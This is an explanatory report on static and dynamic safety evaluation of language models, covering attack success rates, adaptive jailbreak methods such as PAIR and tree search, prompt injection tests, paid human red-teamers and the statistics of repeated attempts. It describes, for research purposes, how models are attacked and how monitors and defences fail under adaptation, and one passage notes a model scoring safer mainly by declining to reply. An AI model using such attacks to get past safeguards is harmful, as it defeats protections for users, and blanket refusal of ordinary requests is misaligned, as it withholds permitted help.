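# Static and dynamic safety evaluation of language models under repeated adversarial testing

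## What is the difference between static and dynamic safety evaluation?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. In a safety evaluation, a tester measures how reliably a model refuses by sending it a set of harmful requests and counting the acceptable answers. People who want a forbidden answer often reword the request until the model complies. A prompt written to get past a refusal is usually called a jailbreak.

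A static evaluation scores every model on the same fixed set of prompts, written before the test. A dynamic evaluation uses prompts that the tester generates or revises during the test, often in response to the model's last answer. The same model can get very different scores from the two. For example, it may refuse nearly every prompt on a fixed list but comply when an attacker keeps trying. A developer or regulator then has two scores and no obvious rule for choosing between them.

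### One request through both tests

Take a request for help in building a phishing site, a copy of a real website made to steal passwords. In a static test this request is one line in a file. The tester sends it to the model, records the response and passes both to a judge: a person, a rule or another language model that decides whether the response counts as unsafe. The judge returns 1 if the model produced the forbidden content and 0 if it did not. The tester does the same for every other line and takes the average, which is the attack success rate (ASR):

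ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

Here n is the number of requests, Pᵢ is one of them, Rᵢ is the model's response to it, and J is the judge's label. The safety rate is 1 − ASR when both use the same cases and labels. If the judge marks 14 of 200 responses unsafe, the ASR is 7% and the safety rate is 93%.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark from an industry consortium, is a large static evaluation. It includes jailbreaks, but none of its prompts changes in response to a model's answers. Eight models received 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, first in plain form and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. A judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving practical help with it, and a rule for each hazard combines the scores into a single label. A response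 that condemns phishing and then explains how to do it would score 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the wrapped ones, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points.

In a dynamic test, the phishing request is only the starting point. If the model refuses and the judge returns 0, an attacker, normally another language model, reads the refusal and proposes a new prompt. The judge scores the new answer, and the attacker revises again. Each cycle is an attack round, and an attack that uses the target's earlier responses to choose its next attempt is an adaptive attack. The loop ends when the judge records a success or the attack budget runs out. This budget is the limit on the attempts, turns, computation, time or money the attacker may use. Evaluators usually score the request 1 if any round succeeded. If 60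 of the 200 requests succeed within ten rounds, the ASR is 30%, even though the attacker may have sent close to 2,000 prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because the rate measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked.

Some dynamic tests count replies instead of goals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a test that uses long conversations with simulated users in distress and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with one unsafe reply in ten scores 90% on this measure, but would fail if the conversation were scored as a whole. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final response. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878 on the fixed set and 0.913 in the dynamic conversations.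 The higher score doesn't show that the model gets safer under pressure, because the two tests count different things and OpenAI built the fixed set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

### Four meanings of "dynamic"

Researchers use the word "dynamic" for at least four procedures. These differ in what changes during the test and in whether two models being compared still face the same items.

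| Procedure | What changes | Same items for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same domain | The whole prompt set, from one edition to the next | Yes, within an edition |
| A test suite revised over rounds | The prompts, after each round of scoring | No, once revision follows each model's own failures |
| A conversation in which the attacker adapts | Every user message after the opening request | Only the opening request |
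| Repeated tries of one prompt | Only the model's answer, which is partly random | Yes |

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new prompts from the same domain. For safety, a language model writes adversarial prompts based on real incidents from a public database of AI harms. Automatic checks remove prompts that are off the subject, and a small panel of models tries the candidates to give the generator feedback on which ones are too easy. Another run from the same source with different random choices produces a different edition, but every model tested on a given edition gets the same items. Each edition is therefore a static test that no model could have seen before, and it keeps most of the advantages of static testing.

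*AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a legal text such as the EU AI Act, breaks it into rules and has a language model write questions for each rule. In a repeated loop, one model judges the tested model's answers, a second studies which questions it passed and failed, and a third writes harder questions aimed at its weak spots. Because the new questions depend on earlier answers, GPT-5 and Grok 4 get different questions after the first pass.

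Researchers were testing language systems in rounds before today's chatbots existed. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write offensive messages that a detection program would classify as safe. They retrained the program on those messages and had the workers attack the new version, for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this method into a public platform for four language tasks. They advised testers to keep scoring new models on data from earlier rounds and on good static test sets.

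In a conversation, the attacker can adapt at every turn. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, fix the opening request and the judge, and have a second copy of the tested model play a user who keeps pressing after a refusal. They report the share of safe responses at each depth, in conversations that run to 101 turns. Because the attacker shares the target's weights, neither side has the more capable model. However, the attacker's size then varies with the target, so Llama-3.2-3B is tested against an attacker with about 3 billion parameters and Gemma-4-26B against a much larger one. This makes the design poorly suited to finding the safest model, which Salmani and Lewis say was not their aim.

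A test with many turns can still be static. A script of ten user messages written in advance is as static as a single question, and OpenAI's card refers to the company's earlier "static multi-turn methods". Wong, in *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, a 2025 workshop talk, criticised fixed datasets and single isolated interactions together, but a tester can change one without changing the other. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), for example, is an adaptive test that involves no conversation with the user. It tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, in this case web content. For each task, the search tries up to 64 versions of the planted text and stops at the first that works.

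Repeated tries of one prompt are hardly dynamic, since the prompt never changes. They are included here because most attack budgets allow them, and each extra try gives the model another chance to fail even if the attacker has learned nothing. The effect of repetition on the measured success rate depends on the scoring rule. ASR at k attempts, the share of harmful goals achieved at least once in k tries, cannot fall as k increases. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the rate can drop sharply as the number of repeats goes from one to ten, because prompts that succeeded once by luck no longer count.

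Authors do not agree on the labels either. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) calls an attack "static" if the same text must be used for every question, even though an automated search found that text by trial and error. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) classes established jailbreaks as dynamic testing, while the MLCommons benchmark uses known jailbreaks as a fixed test. The label on a result is therefore a poor guide, and readers have to check what changed in the test and for whom.

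### Why testers use fixed prompts, and why they distrust them

The main advantage of a fixed set is that every model answers the same prompts, so no model scores higher because it got easier ones. It also allows a more precise statistical comparison. OpenAI's card compares each new model with its predecessor using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models received different labels. The test therefore requires both models to answer the same prompts.

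Testing with fixed prompts is also less expensive. One pass through the 1,024 tasks in *BrowseSafe++* takes 1,024 attempts per model, while the adaptive search may need as many as 65,536, not counting what it takes to run the attacker and the judge. Human attackers cost even more. Kiela and colleagues estimate about $1.00 for an example from an adversarial collection, compared with roughly $0.50 for one from an ordinary dataset of the same type. Fixed prompts also make the test repeatable, since another laboratory can run the same file on the same model version next year and expect much the same score, apart from some randomness in the answers.

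The first complaint against static tests is saturation, which occurs when scores cluster so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Safety tests have this problem too. Deniz and colleagues report average scores of at least 99% in one established safety framework and 97.5% in another, which leaves little room for differences larger than noise. Developers can respond to saturation with a harder static test instead of a dynamic one. When OpenAI's standard tests had become "relatively saturated", the company added a harder fixed set drawn from real conversations, and in September 2026 it was still comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests from production and from human testers.

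Leakage into training data is a more awkward problem, because it can raise a score without being detectable from the score itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two routes. A developer may tune a model towards a benchmark by training on similar examples, or the test examples themselves may enter the training data, so that the model recalls answers instead of working them out. The paper found that 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had leaked, as had 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Both benchmarks test ability, so these figures do not carry over to safety benchmarks, but the same mechanism could well affect them. A model that has learned to refuse 500 published prompts will score well on those prompts, however it responds to new ones. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private partly for this reason, although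 the underlying plain requests come from a public practice set.

Fixed tests also contain only attacks that were already known. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, observes that developers fix the weaknesses that old prompts exposed, so a model looks safe on those prompts while new attacks keep appearing. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original planted texts worked on at most 4% of tasks, while revised versions worked on at least 30% against every model. Models may even refuse familiar attacks more readily than plain harmful requests. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models were reacting to the look of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request inside.

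A fixed prompt tests one wording of a harmful goal. A model's refusal of that prompt is weaker evidence about similar wordings than a correct answer to an arithmetic question would be, because rewording a request can change the intent it suggests, and therefore whether the model should refuse, while the answer to an arithmetic question stays the same.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Because an ASR can be produced in many ways, Chouldechova and colleagues use an analogy from medicine to explain when two ASRs can be compared. In their example, 65% of trial patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors care about them as estimates of survival in a wider population. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would not be valid, however many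 patients took part.

An ASR is likewise an estimate of something beyond the test, which statisticians call the estimand. Three choices fix it. The success criterion, s, says exactly which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution, D, says which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each kind carries. The conditions, C, cover the attacker's method, information and resources. For a single attempt the estimand is a probability:

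α = Pr[ s(R; P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D and R produced under C

If the attacker has k attempts and needs only one success, the event inside the brackets becomes "at least one of k responses meets the criterion", and α becomes a different quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave this rule for combining attempts ambiguous.

Two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be meaningfully comparable, which two-year and three-year survival, for example, are not. Measurement validity requires that each observed ASR reflect its estimand, so the prompts in the file must represent D, and the judge must approximate s with errors that do not favour one model over another.

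Prompts meant to be harmful turn out to be borderline or harmless more often than one might expect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests, of which models had complied with between 31% and 52% without being attacked. Ten of the requests were supposed to breach OpenAI's rules on political activity, but they judged that only one clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high attack success rate (ASR) on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety. The criterion for an unsafe response can also be precise but invalid. For example, one could define an unsafe response as any that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without measuring safety.

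A static and a dynamic ASR for the same model estimate different things because they differ by design in the attack conditions C. If s and D stay the same, the gap between the two measures the effect of changing those conditions. The MLCommons benchmark makes this kind of comparison with two sets of fixed prompts. But if the dynamic test also introduces new topics or a new judge, the gap mixes several causes that can't be separated using the two totals alone.

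The framework does not require identical prompts for comparisons between models. If the same attacker, with the same budget and starting goals, writes different prompts for two models, the two ASRs can still estimate comparable quantities, because C describes the procedure rather than the text it produces. The Salmani and Lewis design does not meet this condition, because its attacker changes with the model. Comparing one model's result after three rounds with another's after ten does not meet it either, and a larger sample would make the estimates more precise without making them comparable.

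## How far do safety scores fall when the attack adapts?

Safety scores nearly always get worse when the attacker can adapt, but published estimates of the change range from under ten percentage points to around ninety. The studies use different attackers, goals and budgets, and some change the questions or the grading along with the attack. A fall is easiest to interpret when only the attack has changed. One large fall, for OpenAI's GPT-5, comes from a comparison in which more than the attack changed.

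### GPT-5 and the EU AI Act

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeEvalAgent* that GPT-5's safety rate on questions drawn from the EU AI Act fell from 72.50% to 36.36% as their system made the test harder. They later renamed the system AgenticEval and published the revised paper in July 2026 with the same two figures.

GPT-4.1 splits the regulation into rules and restates each one as a description of what an AI system's output must or must not do. It then searches the web for real cases and writes examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a group of questions for each rule: an open question, a jailbreak version of it, a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false statement and a question about an image. Each question has its own marking criterion or correct answer. These groups make up the initial suite.

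In the loop that follows, GPT-4.1 does the judging and the analysis, and Gemini writes the harder questions. Wang and colleagues ran three iterations, but the first used the initial suite, so only two used revised questions. They tested 11 models against three documents: the AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a set of principles from Singapore's financial regulator. Safety rates fell over the iterations on all three.

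The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each round, but one can work out most of the counts from the percentages (own arithmetic). For most models, the category scores on the AI Act fit a total of 214 questions. Scores on the seed questions, one per rule, are nearly all multiples of 1/27, which suggests 160 initial questions followed by two rounds of 27. GPT-5's scores fit 204 questions, or 160 followed by two rounds of 22. So 72.50% is probably 116 of 160, and 36.36% is probably 8 of 22. With only 22 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 36.36% score runs from about 20% to 57%.

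The main results table almost certainly pools all three rounds. It gives GPT-5 67.16% on the AI Act, and Wang and colleagues do not say why this differs from the other two figures. If GPT-5 passed 13 of 22 questions in the middle round, its total across the three rounds is 116 + 13 + 8 = 137 passes out of 204, or 67.16%. Converting the table's eight category scores to counts and adding them also gives 137 of 204. GPT-5-chat-latest fits the same pattern. Its last-round score of 16.67% is 4 of 24, and its 57.69% in the main table is 120 of 208, where 208 is the initial 160 questions plus two rounds of 24. Since the initial suite supplies 160 of GPT-5's 204 questions, 67.16% is mostly a static score.

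### Did the feedback loop cause the fall?

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in safety scores to the loop, which they say finds and exploits each model's weaknesses. Their own comparisons only partly support this explanation.

For the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also ran three general-purpose jailbreak methods on the seed questions. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites a prompt after each refusal. AutoDAN evolves prompts through a kind of genetic search, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of attack strategies. None of them uses an analysis of the target's failures on the AI Act suite. Yet GPT-5's safety rate on that suite was 37.04% under PAIR and 40.74% under AutoDAN, against 36.36% in the last round of the loop. PAIR's result is 10 of 27 and the loop's is 8 of 22, so a single question more or less would reverse their order. On the NIST framework, GPT-5's safety rate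 was 60.87% under AutoDAN-Turbo and 64.29% under the loop.

The other models show a similar mix. Across the 33 combinations of model and document, the loop produced the lowest safety rate in 15, tied with the best of the other methods in 7, and was beaten by at least one of them in 11 (own count). Comparing the loop with the best of three other methods each time is a demanding test, but the results still do not fit the claim that the refined questions "consistently lead to lower safety rates". A competent attack on the open questions seems to be enough to produce most of the fall.

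Some of the 36-point fall may come from a change in question format rather than from the attack. The initial suite includes multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which test whether a model can recognise the rule. In the paper's worked example, both of the later questions are open-ended. Suppose that two-fifths of the initial questions were of the recognition type and that GPT-5 got 95% of them right, a figure invented for illustration. Its score on the rest would then have been 57.5%, since 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 57.5 = 72.5, and dropping the easy formats would account for 15 of the 36 points. GPT-5's score on the 27 seed questions with no attack would settle the matter, but the paper does not report it.

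The marking also changes, because Gemini writes a new criterion for each new question. One later question in the worked example lists common subscription design practices, a few of them manipulative, and asks how each affects customer retention. A model fails if it analyses the manipulative ones neutrally. Many people would consider that analysis acceptable, and the question could easily appear in a business school course. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the success criterion and the mix of goals have changed along with the attack conditions. GPT-4.1's marks agreed with human marks on 88.33% of a sample from the AI Act questions, but Wang and colleagues don't report agreement by round, so its accuracy on the subtler late questions is unknown.

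In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues tested the loop's effect directly by switching it off, and report that GPT-5's safety rate on the AI Act was then 48.60%. At face value, the loop accounts for about 12 points of the fall. But they describe the system without the loop as a static audit, and do not explain why its score differs from the 72.50% GPT-5 scored on the initial suite, which is the obvious static audit. The 48.60% also cannot come from a round of 22 or 27 questions, because no fraction with a denominator below 107 rounds to it, although 104 of 214 does (own arithmetic). The comparison seems to be between a large pool of questions and a small final round.

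### The same scenarios after one round and after fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) compared scores from two much more similar tests. They built 21 scenarios in which a model carries out a routine task, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. A program checks the output for a specific failure, such as giving a particular vendor a security score of at least 70.

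Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target. Five runs of each scenario for every attacker-target pairing gave 945 runs, 315 against each target. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the program's verdicts. The target had no memory of earlier rounds.

Jain and colleagues could then score the same runs at different cut-offs. After the first round, the ASR was 0.0% for Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini. After all 15 rounds, it was 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and the pooled rate was still rising at the cap. Their ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

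Both scores use the same goals, attackers and success criterion, so the difference comes from the larger attack budget. Its size also depends partly on the scenarios, which Jain and colleagues revised during development to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. Such tuning tends to produce low first-round scores and higher later ones. The successes are also concentrated, with 30 of the 108 in the support-ticket scenario (own arithmetic). In that scenario, the program records a failure whenever a certain referral code appears in a drafted reply, even a reply to the attacker's own ticket. However, the program also misses some real failures. A broader rule, which also catches protected text inside refusals and quotations, raises the total from 108 to 152.

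The number of successful attacks depended heavily on the attacker model. Opus succeeded in 53 of 315 runs, Gemini in 38 and GPT-5.4 in 17 (own arithmetic). A tester using only GPT-5.4 would have found about a third as many successes as one using Opus. The attacker's safety training may be part of the reason, since Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model can refuse to attack.

They also ran a small experiment on whether the attacker learns from the target's replies. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, compared with 0 of 36 without this history. The limit was 15 attempts in both cases. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against 0 is still a clear difference. In another experiment on three scenarios, letting the target see the earlier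 rounds made attacks less successful. They succeeded in 17 of 54 runs, compared with 31 of 54 when the target started afresh each time.

A successful attack can fail when it is repeated. Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful runs three times against each model. The prompts succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the original target and in 11.8% against the other two models. A static test made from these prompts would therefore be much harder for the model they were written against than for the other two, though even that model would pass about a third of the time.

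### Refusing to answer and resisting attack

A model can score well under attack because it withstands the attacker's arguments or because it rarely replies. Franco (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The study covers Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1. The attacks started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, confirmed it.

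The static attacks applied six fixed transformations, such as encodings, to each request, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack was a tree search called TAP. An attacker model writes several candidate prompts, a scorer rates the answers, and the search drops the weak candidates and develops the promising ones. Each search had three levels and kept up to four candidates per level, with three variants of each, so it could send at most 36 prompts. TAP succeeded on 8.52% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.02% against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1.

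The apparent fiftyfold increase for Opus 4.8 compares rates in different units. The static rate is per attempt, with six attempts for each request, while the TAP rate is per request. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, so the increase per request is at least eightfold (own arithmetic). The static score measures how well the models resist old attacks. It doesn't show how often they comply with plain requests, because there is no score for requests without an attack.

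The models differed widely in how often they replied, which affects their safety scores because an empty response can't be harmful. Across the two attack methods that Franco ran on all three, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the attack success rates were much closer together, at 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage.

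The adjusted rates are not strictly comparable, because each covers only the attempts that one model answered, and those attempts differ between models. If Fable 5 stays silent on the most blatant requests and answers the ambiguous ones, its 9.74% comes from a different mix of requests than Opus 4.8's 10.13%. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that all three models answered. Silence also prevents harmful output, so the unadjusted 5.02% is the relevant figure for someone worried about such output. The adjusted rate is more useful to someone who plans to make the model less evasive and wants to know how that would affect its safety.

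Attacks sometimes succeeded without feedback from the target. In PAP, Franco's other common method, an attacker model rewrites the request once to make it persuasive, without seeing any reply from the target. PAP succeeded on only 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 3.00% against Opus 4.8, but on 7.63% against Fable 5.1, close to the 8.75% for full tree search. The later round used a newer attacker model, which could explain part of the difference between the two Fable models. *SDEval* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, also found lower safety scores after changing the wording, the image or both in existing test items, without adapting them to the tested model's answers.

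### Paid attackers

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used people instead of an attacker model. The researchers, working at OpenAI, had trained GPT-5-Mini to prioritize higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. For example, if the operator tells the model to keep a PIN secret, it should not reveal the PIN when the user asks. They then had 127 remote workers attack the original model, the trained version, and the trained version with a monitor that checks each answer for violations. The workers revised their attacks in response to what they saw. For most combinations of system and task type, successful attackers split a $510 bounty, so each earned more when fewer succeeded.

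The workers succeeded on 36.2% of 271 tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task. They succeeded on 11.7% of 265 tasks against the trained model, with an average of 52 attempts, and on 7.1% of 268 tasks when it also had the monitor, with an average of 43. The trained model did better even though it faced more attempts per task. More attempts would be expected if people stop once they succeed.

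Guo and colleagues also report scores on twelve fixed sets of conflicting instructions. The average failure rate on these was 11.1% for the original model and 5.2% for the trained one (own arithmetic). Under human attack, the rates were 36.2% and 11.7%, but the workers attacked different tasks, so the increase only loosely indicates the effect of adaptation. The gap between the two models was about 6 percentage points on the fixed sets and more than 24 under human attack. Here the adaptive test made the improvement easier to see, because the original model had too few failures on the fixed sets for training to remove many.

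The two kinds of test also suggest different decisions about the monitor. On the fixed tests, adding safeguards to the trained model made it only slightly more robust and somewhat less capable. Human attackers succeeded 31 times without the monitor and 19 times with it. That difference could be due to chance, but in a separate experiment, the monitor also slowed the progress of an automated attacker trained against the model.

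The changes are much larger for defences that researchers add to a model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences. The original papers reported an ASR near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12.

### When the successes come early

Continuing an attack over more rounds doesn't always make it more successful. Cisco's paired tests of open-weight models found higher success rates over several turns than with single prompts, but *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found almost no benefit from continuing. The study ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each pairing of five harmful goals with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three attacks succeeded in the first round and one in the second, so allowing up to nine more rounds raised the total only from three to four. In the other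 conversations, the models' answers mostly settled into refusals by the later rounds.

One likely reason is that the attacker was poorly prepared for a long argument. Owiredu-Ashley had fine-tuned it, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on examples of single-turn attacks. In longer trial runs it lost track of its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. In the main experiment it refused three times to write an attack, each time against Gemini, which made Gemini look a little more resistant than it was. The targets also had the whole conversation in memory, and memory reduced the attack success rate in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

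The mean of 1.25 covers only the four successes. The other 11 conversations reached the cap or ended early without success, and a better attacker might have succeeded in some of them in later rounds. Because there was only one conversation per pairing, Owiredu-Ashley makes no claim about the models in general. However, Franco's much larger study shows a similar pattern. About half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first of three steps, before the attacker had much feedback.

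Attacks can succeed early even when the gap between static and adaptive scores is large, because the first message in *ADVERSA* came from a model trained to write attacks and was already a stronger test than a plain request. If most of an adaptive attack's strength comes from an opening written well for its specific goal, a static test could capture much of that strength by having a capable attacker write new prompts for each edition. The results for Fable 5.1 also support this idea. The runs by Jain and colleagues do not, since their attackers wrote fresh openings too and almost never succeeded with them.

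*ADVERSA* also measured how often its three judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, agreed when scoring each response from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A later version of the paper reports that Claude and GPT-5.2 gave identical scores in 59.8% of rounds, Gemini and GPT-5.2 in 51.8%, and Claude and Gemini in 40.9%. Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that judges are unreliable in adversarial tests. But the disagreement hardly affects the count of successes, because it was concentrated between scores 1 and 2, which are both refusals, and all three judges agreed on each of the four successes. It would matter more in a study that reported average compliance scores.

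### A harder test or a weaker model?

The table gives every result as an ASR, so a rise here is a fall in safety.

| Study | Cases | Attack budget | ASR before | ASR after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 on the AI Act | About 160, then about 22 | Two rounds of revised questions | 27.5% | 63.6% | Questions, formats and marking criteria |
| Jain and colleagues | 315 runs per model | 15 rounds | 0.0–1.0% | 7.9–16.8% | Nothing |
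| Franco, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 7,826 requests | Up to 36 prompts per request | 0.04–0.17% | 5.0–8.5% | Unit of counting |
| Guo and colleagues, without the monitor | 265–271 tasks per model | 33–52 attempts on average | 5.2–11.1% | 11.7–36.2% | Tasks |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 15 conversations | 10 rounds | 20.0% | 26.7% | Nothing |

When a tester targets a model's weak spots, the safety score can fall even though the model has not changed. Suppose a model mishandles 100 of 1,000 possible questions about a rule. A random sample gives a safety rate of about 90%. If the tester then finds a cluster of 100 questions that contains 60 of the failures, and draws the next round from that cluster, the safety rate drops to 40%, although the model still mishandles 10% of the questions overall. The 60 failures are real and the developer should want to know about them, but 40% is not an estimate of how the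 model behaves with any group of users, except perhaps those who have found the same cluster.

The AgenticEval result is at least partly a fall of this kind, since the loop is designed to find such clusters. It could also reflect a real weakness, because PAIR produced much the same score from the seed questions without using the loop's analysis. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 36-point fall is due to each.

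When the goals and the success criterion stay fixed, a fall in the safety score is better evidence that people had overrated the model. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Gemini failed in 1.0% of runs after one round and 16.8% after fifteen, on the same tasks and by the same criterion. The first figure is still a correct measure of how Gemini copes with a single attempt by those attackers, but anyone who took it as a measure of how Gemini copes with a persistent attacker underestimated its failure rate by a factor of about 17.

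Even this fall does not show that the attackers learned anything, because they had fifteen chances to succeed instead of one. The difference between 13 successes in 36 and 0 in 36 suggests that learning mattered a great deal in those three scenarios, but the 945 main runs had no such control.

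## How much of the fall comes from trying more often?

A model's answers are partly random, so some of the fall in safety scores under adaptive attack comes from the number of attempts alone. The size of this effect depends on how the risk of failure is distributed across prompts, which a score from one attempt per prompt does not measure.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a model gives the forbidden answer to a prompt with probability p each time someone sends it, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

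1 − (1 − p)^k

If every prompt in the test has the same p, this is also the expected ASR at k attempts. A risk of 1% per attempt becomes about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100.

In practice some prompts are much riskier than others. If prompt i has its own probability pᵢ and there are n prompts, the expected ASR is the average

ASR at k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

With one attempt per prompt, ASR at k is the mean of the prompts' attack success probabilities, but with more attempts it also depends on their spread. For a given mean, it is highest when all prompts have the same probability, because a second success on the same prompt doesn't raise the score. It can't exceed the share of prompts with a probability above zero.

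Repeated attempts can reverse which of two models looks safer, even if the attacker never adapts. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of giving a forbidden answer on each attempt at any prompt, while model B always complies with 5% of the prompts and never with the rest. With one attempt per prompt, A is expected to fail on 2% of prompts and B on 5%. With three independent attempts, A is expected to fail at least once on about 5.9% of prompts, while B stays at 5% (this report's arithmetic).

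| Attempts per prompt | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 5.0% |

B looks worse on one attempt, but A looks worse from the third attempt on. Which model is safer depends on the kind of harm. If the harm grows with the number of forbidden answers, B is worse however many attempts are made, since it produces five per hundred responses and A produces two. If an attacker needs only one forbidden answer, A is much worse against someone who keeps trying. B is also easier to repair, because running each prompt once reveals every prompt it fails on.

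### How unevenly real models fail

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's compliance varies when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed fixes the particular random choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

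Changing only the seed caused some of these flips. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts got more than one label across the five seeds. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% did. The judge caused part of this variation, and Larsen attributes at least 9 of one model's 81 flips at temperature 0 to the judge alone.

A change from refusal to a partial answer with warnings counts as a flip, so not every flip is a safety failure. Many flips also occur where the rule is vague. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt counted as unstable if no label covered at least 16 of its 20 responses. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts.

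Llama, a real model, was far from model A because most of its risk was in a minority of prompts. The judge in that closer study rated 5.9% of Llama's responses as fully compliant. If every prompt had carried a 5.9% risk, about 70% would have drawn at least one fully compliant response in 20 tries. The actual share was at most 38%, because only 32% of prompts changed label and at most another 6% could have drawn full compliance every time (own arithmetic).

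Larsen also reports that a single response from Llama matches the majority label of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know the model's usual behaviour, but it is little help in judging the risk from persistent attackers. A prompt that draws compliance twice in 20 tries has "refuse" as its majority label, and an attacker needs only one of those two responses.

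Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature can change how risk is distributed across prompts while barely changing the average. They gave two Llama 2 chat models 100 harmful prompts and sampled 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 decoding settings. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR at 49 attempts rose with temperature throughout. At higher temperatures, many risky prompts became less risky and many prompts with almost no risk gained a little, so the models became less like B and more like A.

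The reason for this experiment was that an earlier paper had compared two attacks using very different numbers of attempts. One attack, which only varies the decoding settings, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% when the best of 392 responses to each prompt was counted. The other, which searches for an adversarial suffix, had an ASR of 31% with a single response per prompt. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

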